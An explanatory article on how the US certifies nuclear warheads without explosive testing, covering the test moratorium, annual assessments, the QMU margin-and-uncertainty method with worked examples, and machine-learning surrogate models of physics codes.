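# Machine learning and language models in nuclear stockpile stewardship

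## How the United States certifies warheads without explosive tests

Stockpile stewardship is the US programme that keeps nuclear warheads safe and reliable without exploding any of them. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), a semi-autonomous part of the Department of Energy, runs it through three weapons laboratories, four production plants and the former test site in Nevada. Scientists there rely on computer simulations, experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion, inspections of warheads pulled out of service, and records of US nuclear tests up to 1992. Over the past decade they have added machine learning to this work and, more recently, commercial language models.

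### Why testing stopped

The United States carried out 1,054 nuclear tests, by its own count. The last, Divider, took place in Nevada on 23 September 1992. Shortly afterwards, President George H. W. Bush reluctantly signed the Hatfield-Exon-Mitchell amendment, which suspended testing for nine months. The amendment allowed up to 15 more tests before the end of September 1996, but only to fix specific safety or reliability problems.

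The laboratories never got those tests. The physicist Frank von Hippel, who was on the winning side of the argument, recalls the debate in *The Decision to End U.S. Nuclear Testing* (2019). In the spring of 1993 the new energy secretary, Hazel O'Leary, received a request to approve all 15 and surprised her staff by asking to hear the arguments first. Von Hippel, one of the outsiders she invited, doubted the technical case and had the impression that the laboratories had no specific worry about the reliability of any warhead. Sandia's director then offered, in effect, to go along with her if the laboratories received as much money for not testing as they had for testing. The defence secretary, the secretary of state and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff all opposed O'Leary, but President Clinton took her side and extended the moratorium that July. The White House did then keep the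 weapons programme's funding at no less than $3.6 billion a year.

Clinton signed the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty in 1996, but the Senate rejected it in 1999 and it has never entered into force. In December 2025, Congress placed domestic law on the stockpile in chapter 602 of title 10 of the U.S. Code, *Nuclear Weapons Stockpile Matters*. Section 6121 keeps the old rule, which bars underground tests after 30 September 1996 unless a foreign state tests after that date, "at which time the prohibition on United States nuclear testing is lifted". India, Pakistan and North Korea have all tested since, so on a plain reading the statutory ban has lapsed and presidential policy now keeps the United States from testing. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2025) calls this moratorium voluntary. President Trump put it in some doubt with statements in October and November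 2025, but it was still in place in July 2026, when GAO's *National Nuclear Security Administration* (2026) described it.

Section 6111 of the same chapter still obliges the energy secretary to keep the stockpile safe, secure and reliable without underground testing.

### What took the place of the tests

An explosive test checked everything about a design at once, including things nobody had thought to ask about. The National Academies report *Peer Review and Design Competition in the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2015) described testing as in some sense the ultimate peer review of a design. Without it, the laboratories have to combine separate pieces of evidence to judge whether a warhead will work.

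The physics code, a large program that numerically solves the equations of a physical system, connects the parts of this process. Experiments, which GAO divides into several kinds, supply the physics that goes into the code and the measurements that check it. In a hydrodynamic experiment, scientists put a stand-in for plutonium under so much pressure and shock that it begins to flow like a liquid. In a subcritical experiment, they compress real plutonium with high explosives but stay below a self-sustaining chain reaction. The United States had done this 34 times under the moratorium by May 2024. High-energy-density experiments reproduce extreme temperatures and pressures in the laboratory. The best-known site is the National Ignition Facility at Livermore, where 192 lasers compress a small fuel capsule until it fuses. This process is called inertial confinement fusion, or laser fusion for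 short. Researchers publish much of their work on it, so it is the main public test case for the methods that weapons scientists use in secret.

The laboratories learn how age affects real warheads through inspection. Technicians regularly take warheads apart and examine them (NNSA, 2007). They reassemble most of them and return them to the stockpile, but some inspections are so thorough that they destroy components, including the pit, the warhead's plutonium core.

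Los Alamos National Laboratory also keeps tens of millions of records in a classified library, including a folder for each past test with drawings, instrument layouts and the resulting data. In the laboratory's *Foundation of stockpile confidence*, its annual assessment coordinator calls this library the starting point of every year's work. Many of the records exist nowhere else, and they include measurements from full nuclear explosions, which today's experiments cannot supply.

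In an interview with The Next Platform in the late 2010s, Matt Leininger of Livermore described how scientists combine simulations and experiments. They run a code many times with different values for its uncertain inputs to find which inputs add the most uncertainty to the result. They then study those inputs with experiments and a few very large simulations, use what they learn to put a better approximate model into the code, and repeat the process. The goal is a prediction with accurate error bars.

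### Who does what

Los Alamos, founded in 1943, and Livermore, founded in 1952, design the nuclear explosive part of each warhead and remain responsible for it as long as it is in service. Los Alamos is responsible for the B61 bomb and the W76, W78 and W88 missile warheads, and Livermore for the B83, W80 and W87. Sandia, the engineering laboratory for all of these weapons, designs the non-nuclear components that arm, fuze and fire them, and it integrates the whole system.

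The plants make and maintain the hardware. The Department of Defense's *NNSA Nuclear Security Enterprise* divides the work as follows:

- Kansas City makes or buys non-nuclear parts.
- Pantex, in Texas, makes high-explosive components and assembles, repairs and dismantles warheads.
- Y-12, in Tennessee, handles uranium components.
- Savannah River, in South Carolina, handles tritium, and NNSA plans to make pits there as well as at Los Alamos.

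The Nevada site hosts the subcritical experiments. Contractors run all eight sites, with about 59,000 employees between them.

### The annual assessment

Every year the heads of the three laboratories and the commander of US Strategic Command, the military headquarters in charge of nuclear forces, must assess the warheads for which they are responsible. Under Section 6117 of the U.S. Code, they assess safety, reliability, performance or military effectiveness, depending on the official. Each must report whether any underground test is necessary to resolve a problem and, if so, which test and why no alternative would work. Each also lists tests that might be useful but are not necessary. The laboratory heads must also state whether their "science-based tools and methods" are adequate.

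The reports go to the energy or defence secretary and to the Nuclear Weapons Council, a joint body of the two departments, by 1 December. The secretaries pass them unchanged to the President by 1 February, adding comments if they wish. The President forwards everything to Congress by 15 March. If that does not happen, the officials who submitted the reports brief the defence committees themselves by the end of the month. The submissions are classified, so almost none of their content is public.

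The public record shows how at least one laboratory, Los Alamos, produces its letter. *The Annual Assessment Reporting Process* (Shalles, 2020) describes the cycle from the tasking letter that NNSA sends in January. Managers of each warhead programme write a report with their Sandia counterparts, taking it through three drafts between March and July. As the law requires, a "red team" with experts from all three laboratories reads the drafts, interviews staff and challenges the conclusions. Four separate teams from Livermore also make their own assessments of the four Los Alamos weapons; the law allows these teams but does not require them. The director signs by the end of September. Los Alamos says the work involves more than 1,000 staff over nearly 14 months, so each cycle begins before the previous one has ended.

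According to Shalles, nobody performs a calculation or an experiment especially for the annual report. The report summarises work that was already under way and relies on the warhead's original certification.

### How certification differs

Certification is a laboratory's formal judgement that a design meets its requirements. It comes at the end of a development programme for a new or altered design, whereas the annual assessment covers the whole stockpile. For the Navy's refurbished W76-1, the directors of Sandia and Los Alamos both signed the final development report, and the Los Alamos director added a letter certifying the yield, Sandia LabNews reported. Such judgements rest on comparing each margin, the distance between predicted and minimum acceptable performance, with the uncertainty in it.

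Laboratories have certified changed warheads without a test before. In 2007 the first W88 with a newly made replacement pit entered the stockpile, and NNSA credited experiments, supercomputers and improved models. Under section 6116, any change that NNSA makes through its stockpile management programme must now be "well understood and certifiable without the need to resume underground nuclear weapons testing". Section 6120 requires the energy secretary to get specific authorisation from Congress to take a new or modified weapon beyond the early study phases. A weapon counts as new if its pit or its canned subassembly (a sealed unit containing other nuclear components) was neither in the stockpile nor in production on 2 December 2002. It counts as modified if such a component was in the stockpile on that date and engineers are now altering it to meet a different military requirement.

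The balance is shifting from assessing existing designs towards certifying altered ones. For roughly two decades after 1992, the government mostly refurbished existing warheads (Congressional Research Service, *The U.S. Nuclear Security Enterprise*, 2024). The Department of Energy now plans to run seven warhead modernisation programmes at once, according to its budget request for fiscal year 2027, and the head of NNSA, Williams (2026), told Congress that scientific stewardship alone will no longer define the agency. An annual assessment is mostly a check on whether a design that worked in Nevada has changed. An altered design has never been exploded in quite that form, so the further the alteration goes, the more certification depends on simulation.

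### Expensive runs, scarce data

Simulation takes a lot of computing because one run is never enough. Leininger spoke of thousands upon thousands of jobs in a single uncertainty study, and an invented example shows why. Suppose a code has ten uncertain inputs and an analyst tries just three values of each, in every combination. That makes 3¹⁰, or 59,049, runs. At ten hours a run, one after another, the study would take about 67 years. Analysts avoid this by running jobs in parallel and choosing combinations carefully, but the number of runs grows so fast with each added input that a faster computer lets them add only one or two more.

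A surrogate model is therefore appealing. It is a fast statistical or neural approximation that learns from a limited set of the code's runs and is then used in place of the code. If the surrogate is a thousand times faster, the same study takes 25 days, plus the time for the training runs.

Machine learning for warhead certification is limited by a shortage of test data. *Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Deterrence Strategy* (Ahrens, Debardeleben and colleagues, 2023) estimates that a sufficiently faithful machine-learning model typically needs tens of thousands to millions of training examples. The United States conducted only 1,054 nuclear tests, spread over 47 years and many different designs. Laboratories can pay for more code runs but cannot conduct more nuclear tests, so the examples have to come mostly from simulation. A surrogate model trained on simulations inherits the code's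 errors, so it can match the code perfectly and still be wrong about the warhead. Only measurements can expose such errors, and the newest measurement of a full explosion dates from 1992. Questions about older parts or altered designs also push the model towards extrapolating beyond its data.

Section 6113 requires the energy secretary to keep clear criteria for judging whether stewardship tools give enough certainty. The section does not mention machine learning, but a surrogate model used in an assessment would presumably count as such a tool, and a laboratory director would then have to vouch for it in the yearly letter.

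### The plan for AI, and the machines to run it

Staff of the three laboratories and NNSA wrote the 2023 strategy for the Advanced Simulation and Computing programme, which has developed the weapons codes and paid for the computers since the 1990s. Ahrens and colleagues divide a warhead's life into four phases and look for gains in each.

In discovery, the aim is for machine learning to combine measurements with small-scale simulations and predict the properties of materials, for instance to find high explosives that are safer to handle. In design optimisation, surrogates would let designers explore far more options than they can simulate directly, and search for parts that are cheaper, longer-lived or easier to make. In manufacturing and certification, the plants often make small numbers of unusual parts, and one bad part can be catastrophic, so the hope is to screen for defects automatically,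 much as radiologists use AI to read scans. For maintenance and surveillance, the plan is to compare inspection data with a "digital twin", a simulation that engineers keep matched to a particular component. Language models trained on classified documents would help trace the cause of a defect.

Most of this is expectation. The strategy gives one performance figure, that surrogates have run up to a thousand times faster than direct simulation with "only limited degradation in accuracy", but it doesn't name the simulation or quantify the loss. Until researchers can establish how far such models can be trusted, Ahrens and colleagues want high-consequence decisions to rest on validated solutions or to keep a human in the workflow.

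This work has since become part of the larger Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order in November 2025 to link the Department of Energy's supercomputers, experimental facilities, AI systems and data. Its stated aim is to double the productivity of American research within a decade. Livermore's deputy director Brad Wallin told SIGNAL Media in *The LLNL Recruits Emerging Technologies for Nuclear Missile Modernization* that the attraction for the weapons programme is new materials, faster design work and a digital connection between the designers and the plants.

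The main computer for weapons simulation is El Capitan at Livermore, which all three laboratories share. It performs about 2.8 quintillion calculations a second, roughly 20 times as many as its predecessor, and moved to classified work in 2025. Wallin says that it lets designers work through three-dimensional simulations much faster. Livermore did not buy it for AI, but its 44,000 graphics processors are well suited to AI, and staff have begun to try using it that way. Los Alamos runs OpenAI's models on its Venado computer. Two more computers there, Mission and Vision, should be fully in service in 2027 and 2028. NNSA (2026) intends to use both from the start for conventional simulation and for AI agents, which are language models that plan steps, run software and act on the results.

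## Margins, uncertainties and the calculation behind a certification

In 2001, Livermore and Los Alamos began to develop a method of comparing margins with uncertainties, which they call "quantification of margins and uncertainties", or QMU. Goodwin and Juzaitis (2006), associate directors at Livermore and Los Alamos respectively, gave the laboratories' joint account of it in *National Certification Methodology for the Nuclear Weapons Stockpile*, which had circulated as a draft since 2003. David Sharp and Merri Wood-Schultz described the method for a wider audience in *Los Alamos Science* in 2003.

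The laboratories needed QMU for management as much as for physics. In 2004 NNSA asked JASON, a group of independent scientists who advise the government, to review it. *Quantifications of Margins and Uncertainties (QMU)* (Eardley, Abarbanel and colleagues, 2005) recalled that in the first years without testing, many people saw the laboratories' research as a "giant sandbox" with no clear connection to any particular warhead. QMU was supposed to supply that connection. Managers can use thin margins and large uncertainties to identify which experiments to fund next.

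Accounts differ on how quickly the laboratories adopted the method. In a letter printed in GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2006), NNSA maintained that they had used it in all of the 2005 assessments. In 2009 the National Academies' National Research Council judged that the method's role in the annual assessment was growing but still limited.

### Gates and cliffs

Experts first identify the quantities that are critical to whether a warhead works. At Los Alamos they treat the explosion as a sequence of events and pick out "performance gates", the points where some quantity has to lie within limits for the next stage to work. Livermore's experts start from the ways in which a warhead could fail, for instance because a material has aged or a plant has changed how it makes a part, and collect them in a "watch list". For each critical quantity, experts at both laboratories estimate how far it is from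 failure and how uncertain that distance is.

Eardley and colleagues explain the idea with a petrol engine. If the spark in a cylinder is well above the minimum strength needed, the fuel burns and the energy released hardly depends on the spark's exact strength. If the spark is too weak, the fuel doesn't ignite. Between the two, the output drops so steeply that engineers call it a cliff. Ordinary error analysis multiplies the error in each input by the output's sensitivity to that input, which assumes that the output changes roughly in a straight line. This works well for a strong spark, but near the cliff a slightly colder cylinder can make the difference between full power and none, so it is more useful to estimate how far the spark is from the edge. *Quantifying "Cliffs" in Design Space* (2014) works through the mathematics of spark ignition as a simple stand-in for igniting a laser-fusion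 capsule.

The National Research Council's *Use of the QMU Methodology*, a chapter of the 2009 review, gives the arithmetic for a simple gate. Let V be the best estimate of the quantity at the low end of its normal range, and T the best estimate of the threshold that it has to exceed. The margin is then

M = V − T

The true value could be as much as U₁ lower than V, and the true threshold could be as much as U₂ higher than T, so the total uncertainty U is U₁ + U₂. In the worst credible case, the device still passes the gate if V − U₁ is greater than T + U₂. This is equivalent to M being greater than U, or M/U being above 1.

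Suppose a spark delivers 50 units of energy and the fuel needs 30. The spark could be 8 units weaker than expected, and the fuel could need 6 more. In the worst case, the spark delivers 42 units and the fuel needs 36, so the engine still starts. The margin M is 20, the uncertainty U is 14, and the ratio M/U is 1.43.

A ratio of exactly 1 would put the worst credible case at the threshold of failure. The laboratories want a higher ratio because their estimates of U are themselves uncertain, and the worst credible case may not be the worst possible one. Goodwin and Juzaitis therefore wanted margins to exceed uncertainties "significantly", but GAO pointed out that they did not define the word. Eardley and colleagues looked at several weapons and found that most of the ratios were between 2 and 10. One component fell short, so its designers changed it and accepted a slightly lower ratio elsewhere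 in the weapon.

Published ratios of margin to uncertainty (U) use different scales. Eardley and colleagues define margin as what is left after subtracting U, so their ratio is always 1 lower than the usual one, and the pass mark is 0 instead of 1. They calculate that a ratio of 2 on their scale, or 3 on the usual scale, gives better than 99.8% assurance if errors follow a bell curve and U is one standard deviation. If extreme errors are more common than a bell curve allows, the ratio has to be much higher for the same assurance.

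### Where the uncertainty comes from

Natural variation is the difference between one finished device and the next. Two laser-fusion capsules from the same batch are never equally smooth or thick. Better manufacturing reduces this variation, but some physical processes may amplify tiny differences, as the weather does. Eardley and colleagues could not establish how far this applies to nuclear weapons, because the United States never ran a long series of identical tests. An occasional odd result in the old data could be due to chance or to a definite cause that nobody found.

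A poorly known input, such as how strongly a hot capsule wall absorbs X-rays, has one true value that scientists have not measured well enough. More experiments can narrow the range of possible values, but more careful manufacturing will not.

The National Research Council committee used two hypothetical cases to show why it matters whether uncertainty comes from variation between devices or from incomplete knowledge. In the first, loose manufacturing means that 90% of devices work and 10% fail. In the second, the devices are practically identical, but scientists are unsure about a material property, so there is a 90% chance that every device works and a 10% chance that none does. A report that gave "90%" would be correct in both cases, but using two devices raises the chance of at least one success to 99% in the first case and leaves it at 90% in the second. A mistake about the physics,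 or an error in a physics code or a surrogate trained on it, affects every warhead of a type at once, so adding spare warheads of that type does not compensate for it.

Numerical error arises because a code divides space into cells and time into steps, and solves its equations approximately on each. The answer should stop changing noticeably as the cells and steps shrink. In 2009 the committee reported that even the best supercomputers were too small and slow to reach that point with the best physics models. Halving the width of the cells in three dimensions requires eight times as many cells and usually twice as many time steps, or 16 times the work. At that rate, a computer a thousand times faster would reduce the cell width by a factor of less than six.

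Missing physics covers processes that a code treats crudely or leaves out, including some that nobody has thought of. Scientists can measure the resulting error only by comparing the code with experiments, and even then other errors obscure it. At the time of the committee's review, laboratory staff adjusted certain parameters in the codes, called knobs, until the results fitted a chosen set of old data. A knob can compensate for a coarse mesh as easily as for a missing process. The committee warned that scientists could then blame the wrong cause and spend a lot of money studying it. Bayesian calibration, which assigns probabilities to the possible knob settings, makes the adjustment more disciplined but does not by itself distinguish mesh error from missing physics.

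### Why one answer takes thousands of runs

To find out how much the uncertain inputs matter, an analyst runs the code repeatedly, each time picking a new random value for each of them from its plausible range. After enough runs, the spread of the outputs shows how much uncertainty the inputs cause.

With random sampling, the number of runs needed depends mostly on the precision required and very little on the number of inputs, whereas testing every combination of values takes exponentially more runs as inputs are added. A hundred random runs are enough to estimate the standard deviation of a normally distributed output to within about 7%.

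Rare failures increase the number of runs needed. If one combination of inputs in 100 leads to failure, a study of 100 runs has a 37% chance of missing the problem completely. Estimating that failure rate to within a tenth of its value takes about 10,000 runs. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 1,000, an analyst needs about 3,000 runs without a failure. These figures are for one design in one condition, and a laboratory also has to consider different ages and temperatures. Analysts can save some runs by spreading the samples evenly across each input's range, though this helps more with estimating the average than with estimating the rate of rare failures. A surrogate helps more because each of its runs takes almost no computing time.

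Even when runs take little computing time, the results depend on the inputs being right. In the studies the committee saw in 2007 and 2008, analysts had varied a small set of inputs and treated every value within a chosen range as equally likely, so the width of the result depended on the choice of ranges. Adding more uncertain inputs would almost certainly have widened it. The committee also objected to the often unstated assumption that a code with known flaws would still respond correctly to changes in its inputs. Sampling also leaves out numerical error, which the laboratories did not estimate in practice at that time.

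When a warhead is simulated in stages, variations in one stage do not carry over into the next unless designers step in, so somebody has to decide how to combine the separate uncertainties. The committee's ideal was to sample all the inputs together and run the whole system from start to finish for each sample. This would combine the uncertainties automatically, at least those that come from the inputs. It takes far more computing, however, so analysts usually need a rule for combining them.

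### A worked example

A hypothetical device must produce at least 100 units of output. The code predicts 130, so the margin M is 30. For simplicity, the requirement is exact, and the prediction has uncertainties of 12 from poorly known inputs, 9 from numerical error and 8 from missing physics.

One common rule is to square the errors, add the squares and take the square root:

U = √(12² + 9² + 8²) = √289 = 17

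This root sum of squares gives a ratio of 30/17, or 1.76. Another rule adds the errors, which makes U 29 and the ratio 1.03. The same device looks comfortable under the first rule and barely acceptable under the second.

Now suppose the analysts replace the code with a surrogate, which adds an error of 10.

| Rule | U, code only | M/U, code only | U, with surrogate | M/U, with surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
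| Root sum of squares | 17 | 1.76 | 19.7 | 1.52 |
| Direct addition | 29 | 1.03 | 39 | 0.77 |

The surrogate lowers the ratio by about 0.25 under either rule, while switching from the root sum of squares to direct addition lowers it by almost three times as much. The required accuracy of the surrogate also depends on the rule, so engineers can't judge whether a surrogate is accurate enough for certification until the rule is settled. With the root sum of squares, the surrogate's error could grow to 24.7 before the ratio fell to 1, but with direct addition the error could be no larger than 1.

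Eardley and colleagues describe the root sum of squares as customary for independent errors and direct addition as more conservative. Goodwin and Juzaitis divide the margin by the plain sum. The right rule depends on what the numbers represent. If 12, 9 and 8 are hard limits on the errors, addition gives the worst case, an output of 101, and a ratio of 1.03 is enough. If they are standard deviations of independent errors, all three errors are unlikely to be large and in the same direction at once, so the root sum of squares is the better guide.

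Real errors are often partly correlated. If each pair of errors in the example has a correlation of 0.5, U is 23.8 and the ratio is 1.26. Errors seem unlikely to be fully independent when scientists have tuned the same parameters to the same old tests. There may also be no sensible way to assign probabilities to the missing physics. The National Research Council committee concluded that in such cases analysts can only put bounds on the result.

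Livermore and Sandia used one standard deviation for U in the 2007 annual assessment, while Los Alamos used two, according to the National Research Council's *Comparison and Contrast of the Use of QMU*. If the 17 in the example is one standard deviation and the uncertainty follows a bell curve, the device has about a 4% chance of falling short. A laboratory that uses two standard deviations would report a U of 34 and a ratio of 0.88 for the same device, although the risk would be unchanged.

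### What the reviewers objected to

All the outside reviewers thought QMU was worth having. Their doubts were about what goes into the numbers.

Much of the calculation depends on expert judgement. Designers choose the items on the watch list, the thresholds and the ranges of the inputs. For the 2007 assessment, both design laboratories estimated the uncertainty, U, using various calculations, expert judgement or both. The committee did not expect this reliance on judgement to change soon, and it worried that the number of people with enough experience would decline.

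Laboratory officials agreed that QMU relies on judgement and saw nothing wrong with that. They told GAO that judgement would always be part of science, and Livermore's officials added that QMU makes the process easier for peers to examine. That is a reasonable defence, since a colleague can challenge a written range of 5 to 10 more easily than a designer's general feeling that all is well. But a ratio of 1.76 is still no more reliable than the judgement of the people who chose its inputs. Some designers feared instead that QMU would push judgement aside in favour of simulations.

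Eardley and colleagues suggested measuring how good the experts were by counting the nuclear tests that had surprised their planners, either with an unexpected yield or with a yield when nobody expected any. From informal conversations, they guessed there had been about 24 surprises in nearly 1,200 tests, or 2% (2.3% using the official count of tests). They considered this rate acceptable for the stockpile, and probably too pessimistic because scientists have studied today's warheads more closely than earlier ones. They also wanted an independent historian to do a proper count. Without that count, the 2% is only a guess, and it describes experts who could check their ideas with nuclear tests in Nevada.

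The reviewers were less united about failures that nobody has thought of. A ratio can be calculated only for a gate on the list, and the 2009 committee found the list incomplete. It also warned that designers who raise one margin to improve a ratio may cause a different kind of failure, for example by making a weapon more powerful but less safe. Eardley and colleagues also wanted a complete list, but they were impatient with the general worry about "unknown unknowns". They thought it was an argument for stopping everything short of new tests, and that designers already understood nearly all of the relevant physics at least qualitatively.

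Goodwin and Juzaitis called these unknowns the most daunting issue, and wrote that the laboratories should expect a major "surprise" in the stockpile every few years. They proposed more review by peers, outside panels and red teams that could do their own calculations. Such review probably works best for warheads close to those the United States tested, because reviewers have old test results to debate.

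GAO and NNSA disagreed most sharply over the lack of an agreed rule for combining uncertainties. Livermore officials admitted to GAO that their method had limited scientific support. Los Alamos preferred not to calculate a single ratio for a gate, partly because the military might think the method was more formal than it was. GAO wanted the laboratories to understand their differences and reconcile them where necessary. NNSA replied that the two had a "common enough" agreement. It argued that scientists trust a result when different methods lead to it, which is one reason for having two design laboratories.

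NNSA has a point about the value of using varied methods, but its argument only works if somebody compares them. The National Research Council committee also liked the variety, but it had not seen any laboratory make an organised attempt at a comparison. GAO has since marked as implemented its recommendation for a documented, agreed description of QMU. This confirms that the description exists, but not that its rule for combining errors is a good one.

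Mathematicians have proposed more principled rules. *Hypothesis Testing for Validation and Certification* (2013) defines the uncertainty so that the ratio still has a clear meaning in terms of confidence when modelling and validation errors are combined. *Optimal Uncertainty Quantification under General Moment Constraints on Input Subdomains* (2025) provides a way to calculate upper and lower bounds on the probability of failure from whatever partial information is available. More information narrows the bounds but generally takes more computing.

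NNSA's science council reported in 2004 that it had seen no evidence of a method, even in principle, for combining many ratios into one verdict on a warhead. The laboratories answered that they do not attempt this. They treat each kind of failure separately, because a generous margin in one place generally cannot make up for a poor one elsewhere. This is sound engineering, but it does not establish the overall risk. Ten gates that each have a 1% chance of failure have a combined risk of almost 10% if the failures are independent, but only 1% if they all have the same cause.

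These gaps matter most for new designs. According to the National Research Council, NNSA required QMU as part of certifying the Reliable Replacement Warhead, a design proposed in the 2000s that would have drawn on tested weapons without copying any of them. The council's committee thought a laboratory could in principle certify such a warhead without a nuclear test if QMU matured and the design was close enough to ones that had worked in tests in Nevada. It asked the laboratories to look for ways to measure that closeness. At the time, there was no clear way to tell whether a code's errors on a new design would resemble its errors on the old ones without relying heavily on expert judgement.

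## Surrogate models of physics codes

A surrogate model can quickly supply the thousands of results that an uncertainty study needs, but its builders first have to run the physics code many times to train it.

### Building a surrogate step by step

Livermore has published an unusually detailed account of one surrogate, a tool it now calls Professor. Jekel, Sterbentz and colleagues tested it on four fluid problems in *Machine Learning Visualization Tool for Exploring Parameterized Hydrodynamics* (2024). In one, the Rayleigh–Taylor instability, a heavy gas lies on top of a lighter one and the two mix in growing fingers. A closely related instability can ruin a laser-fusion capsule before it ignites.

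The builders first choose which inputs to vary and over what range. Jekel and colleagues chose three: the ratio of the gases' densities, a number describing how the gases respond to compression, and the speed of the initial disturbance. They kept everything else fixed, so the surrogate can't predict the effect of changing it. Its predictions also start to look unphysical when inputs are only 10% outside the chosen ranges.

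Builders must then choose which combinations of inputs to run. A regular grid is wasteful because five values of each of five inputs require 3,125 runs, yet the grid tests only five values of each input. Most builders prefer Latin hypercube sampling, which divides each input's range into as many equally likely intervals as there will be runs and draws one value from each interval. It then shuffles each input's values separately and combines them into runs. With 3,000 runs, every input takes 3,000 different values spread evenly over its range.

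Shuffling the values of each input is essential in Latin hypercube sampling. *Multi-Agent Design Assistant for the Simulation of Inertial Fusion Energy* (Shachar, Fernández-Godino and colleagues, 2025) lists 20 capsule designs that a language-model agent offered as a Latin hypercube sample. In the first ten, all five layer thicknesses rise together, so a surrogate trained on those ten could not separate the effects of the five thicknesses. The sampling pattern is therefore worth checking before using any computer time. *Scalable Topological Data Analysis and Visualization for Evaluating Data-Driven Models* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2019) lists this check as the first task for analysts.

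Jekel and colleagues then ran 2,000 simulations of the two gases and saved density, pressure and four other quantities at 51 moments in each. The saved data came to 328 gigabytes. They trained the surrogate by adjusting its 78 million parameters to reduce the average difference between its predictions and the saved results. The trained model takes up less than one gigabyte.

Before using the surrogate, its builders test it on runs held out of training. Professor followed the overall boundary between the gases well. Late in the simulation, when the boundary breaks up into many fine features, it replaced them with a smooth blur of intermediate density. This would hardly matter for measuring how far the fingers reach, but it could matter a lot for studying how thoroughly the gases mix.

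A good average score on held-out runs can also be misleading. Liu and colleagues, working with laser-fusion simulations, warn that a surrogate may have a low overall error and still be very wrong in small regions where the output changes sharply. These regions, called cliffs in discussions of margins, are often the ones scientists care about most.

If the surrogate passes, analysts query it instead of the code. They may also correct it with real measurements, since so far it has been trained only on simulation output.

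### Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process is a common choice for modeling a single output from up to a few thousand runs. This statistical model assumes that similar inputs give similar outputs, and it returns an error estimate with every prediction.

Let x₁ to xₙ be the inputs of the n training runs, and let y be the column of their outputs, measured from some baseline value. The similarity between two inputs x and x′ is usually something like

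c(x, x′) = s² exp(−d² / 2ℓ²)

Here d is the distance between the two inputs, s is the typical size of the output's variation around the baseline, and ℓ is the distance over which the output changes noticeably. Analysts estimate s and ℓ from the training runs. For a new input x*, the predicted mean and variance are

m(x*) = kᵀ (K + τ²I)⁻¹ y

v(x*) = s² − kᵀ (K + τ²I)⁻¹ k

K is the n-by-n matrix of similarities between pairs of training runs, and k is the column of similarities between x* and each training run. ᵀ turns that column into a row, and ⁻¹ means the matrix inverse. I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. τ² is the variance of any random scatter in the outputs, which is close to zero for a code that always produces the same output from the same input.

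The mean is a weighted sum of the training outputs, in which runs near x* usually have larger weights. The variance is s², the uncertainty without any runs, minus the amount by which the runs reduce the uncertainty at x*.

Suppose the baseline is 100, s is 10, τ is zero, and the only run gave 120. At that run's input, the model predicts 120 with no uncertainty. At a distance of ℓ, it predicts 112, with a standard deviation of 8. At a distance of 3ℓ, it predicts about 100, with a standard deviation of about 10, because the run provides almost no information about inputs that far away.

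Once s, ℓ and τ are set, the variance formula depends only on the locations of the training runs, not their outputs. The error estimate therefore relies on the assumption that the output varies smoothly, which an abrupt change between two training runs violates.

Gaussian processes also need much more computing time and memory as the data grow. Inverting K takes roughly n³ operations, which a computer can do in seconds for 3,000 runs. Liu and colleagues had up to ten million laser-fusion simulations, for which K alone would fill about 800 terabytes. Approximations exist, but Gaussian processes are most attractive when there are few runs and each takes a lot of computing time. *PDE foundation model-accelerated inverse estimation of system parameters in inertial confinement fusion* (Rautela, Scheinker and colleagues, 2026) mentions one such use, in which fusion researchers combine a few detailed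 simulations with many cruder ones.

### Neural networks, from one number to whole fields

A neural network passes the inputs through a series of layers. Each layer takes weighted sums of the previous layer's values and applies a simple nonlinear function to them. Training adjusts the weights. The computing time for each pass through the training data grows only in proportion to the number of runs, so a network can learn from millions of them. However, an ordinary network does not give a variance with its prediction, so its builders must estimate the uncertainty another way.

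The simplest networks predict a single number, such as the energy a capsule releases. This can be very efficient when no other output is needed. Huang and Stuart (2026), in *Cost-Accuracy Trade-offs*, tested a network that predicts the air pressure on a car's surface. A standard code has to calculate the flow throughout the space around the car to get the same answer.

Professor predicts entire fields, such as the density at every point. Its design comes from networks that generate pictures. For the two gases, it turns the three physical inputs and the time into a grid of three cells by one. Eight more layers each double the grid's height and width, producing an image of 768 by 256 points. Each point holds values for six physical quantities, just as each pixel in a photograph holds values for red, green and blue. Jekel and colleagues found that predicting the six quantities together worked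 better than training a separate network for each, because the quantities are closely related.

In that version, each query returns the state at one moment. For laser fusion, Shachar and colleagues use an image with distance from the capsule's centre on one axis and time on the other, so a single query returns the whole implosion. Designers can then look for why a capsule failed, or calculate a quantity that the surrogate's builders hadn't thought of.

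### Training with the equations

Ordinary training uses only examples. Physics-informed training also penalises predictions that break a known law:

loss = average of (prediction − run)² + λ × average of (residual)²

The residual measures how badly a prediction violates an equation. For conservation of mass, for example, the residual is the difference between the change of mass in a small region and the net flow into it. The constant λ sets the weight of the penalty. Builders can calculate the penalty for inputs they have not run, so it helps most where runs are scarce. For that reason, Ahrens and colleagues made the method a research priority in their 2023 strategy.

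There is some evidence that adding a physics-based penalty during training works for shocks. In *Data-driven modeling of shock physics by physics-informed MeshGraphNets*, Zhang, Mallon and colleagues (2026) tested this on a textbook blast wave. Their network was more accurate outside its training range than the same kind of network without the penalty. But the blast wave is a single idealised problem with a well-known solution, much simpler than an implosion with several materials and radiation.

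The best-known variant, the physics-informed neural network, can do without simulation runs to learn from, because it finds a solution by minimising the residual of the governing equations. It has done badly as a replacement for ordinary solvers. *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (McGreivy and Hakim, 2024) reports that such networks are orders of magnitude slower than standard methods and often fail to reach a reasonable answer. The penalty also doesn't guarantee that the physical law holds, because it only discourages violations during training, whereas many standard codes conserve mass by construction.

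### Replacing a whole code or one slow part

Professor replaces the entire code, taking its inputs and producing the finished fields. A surrogate can also replace only the code's slowest part. In a laser-fusion simulation, this could be the calculation of how strongly hot matter absorbs radiation, which the code repeats in many cells at every time step.

Replacing only the slow part of a code with a neural network gives a smaller speedup than replacing the whole code. If the slow part takes 80% of the running time and a network does it 100 times faster, the new run takes 20% + 0.8% = 20.8% of the old time, so the code is 4.8 times faster. Even an infinitely fast network could not make the code more than five times faster. But the rest of the code still solves its equations as before, and the network has a narrower task to learn. Because the code calls the network millions of times, small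 errors can build up or push the simulation into conditions outside the network's training data.

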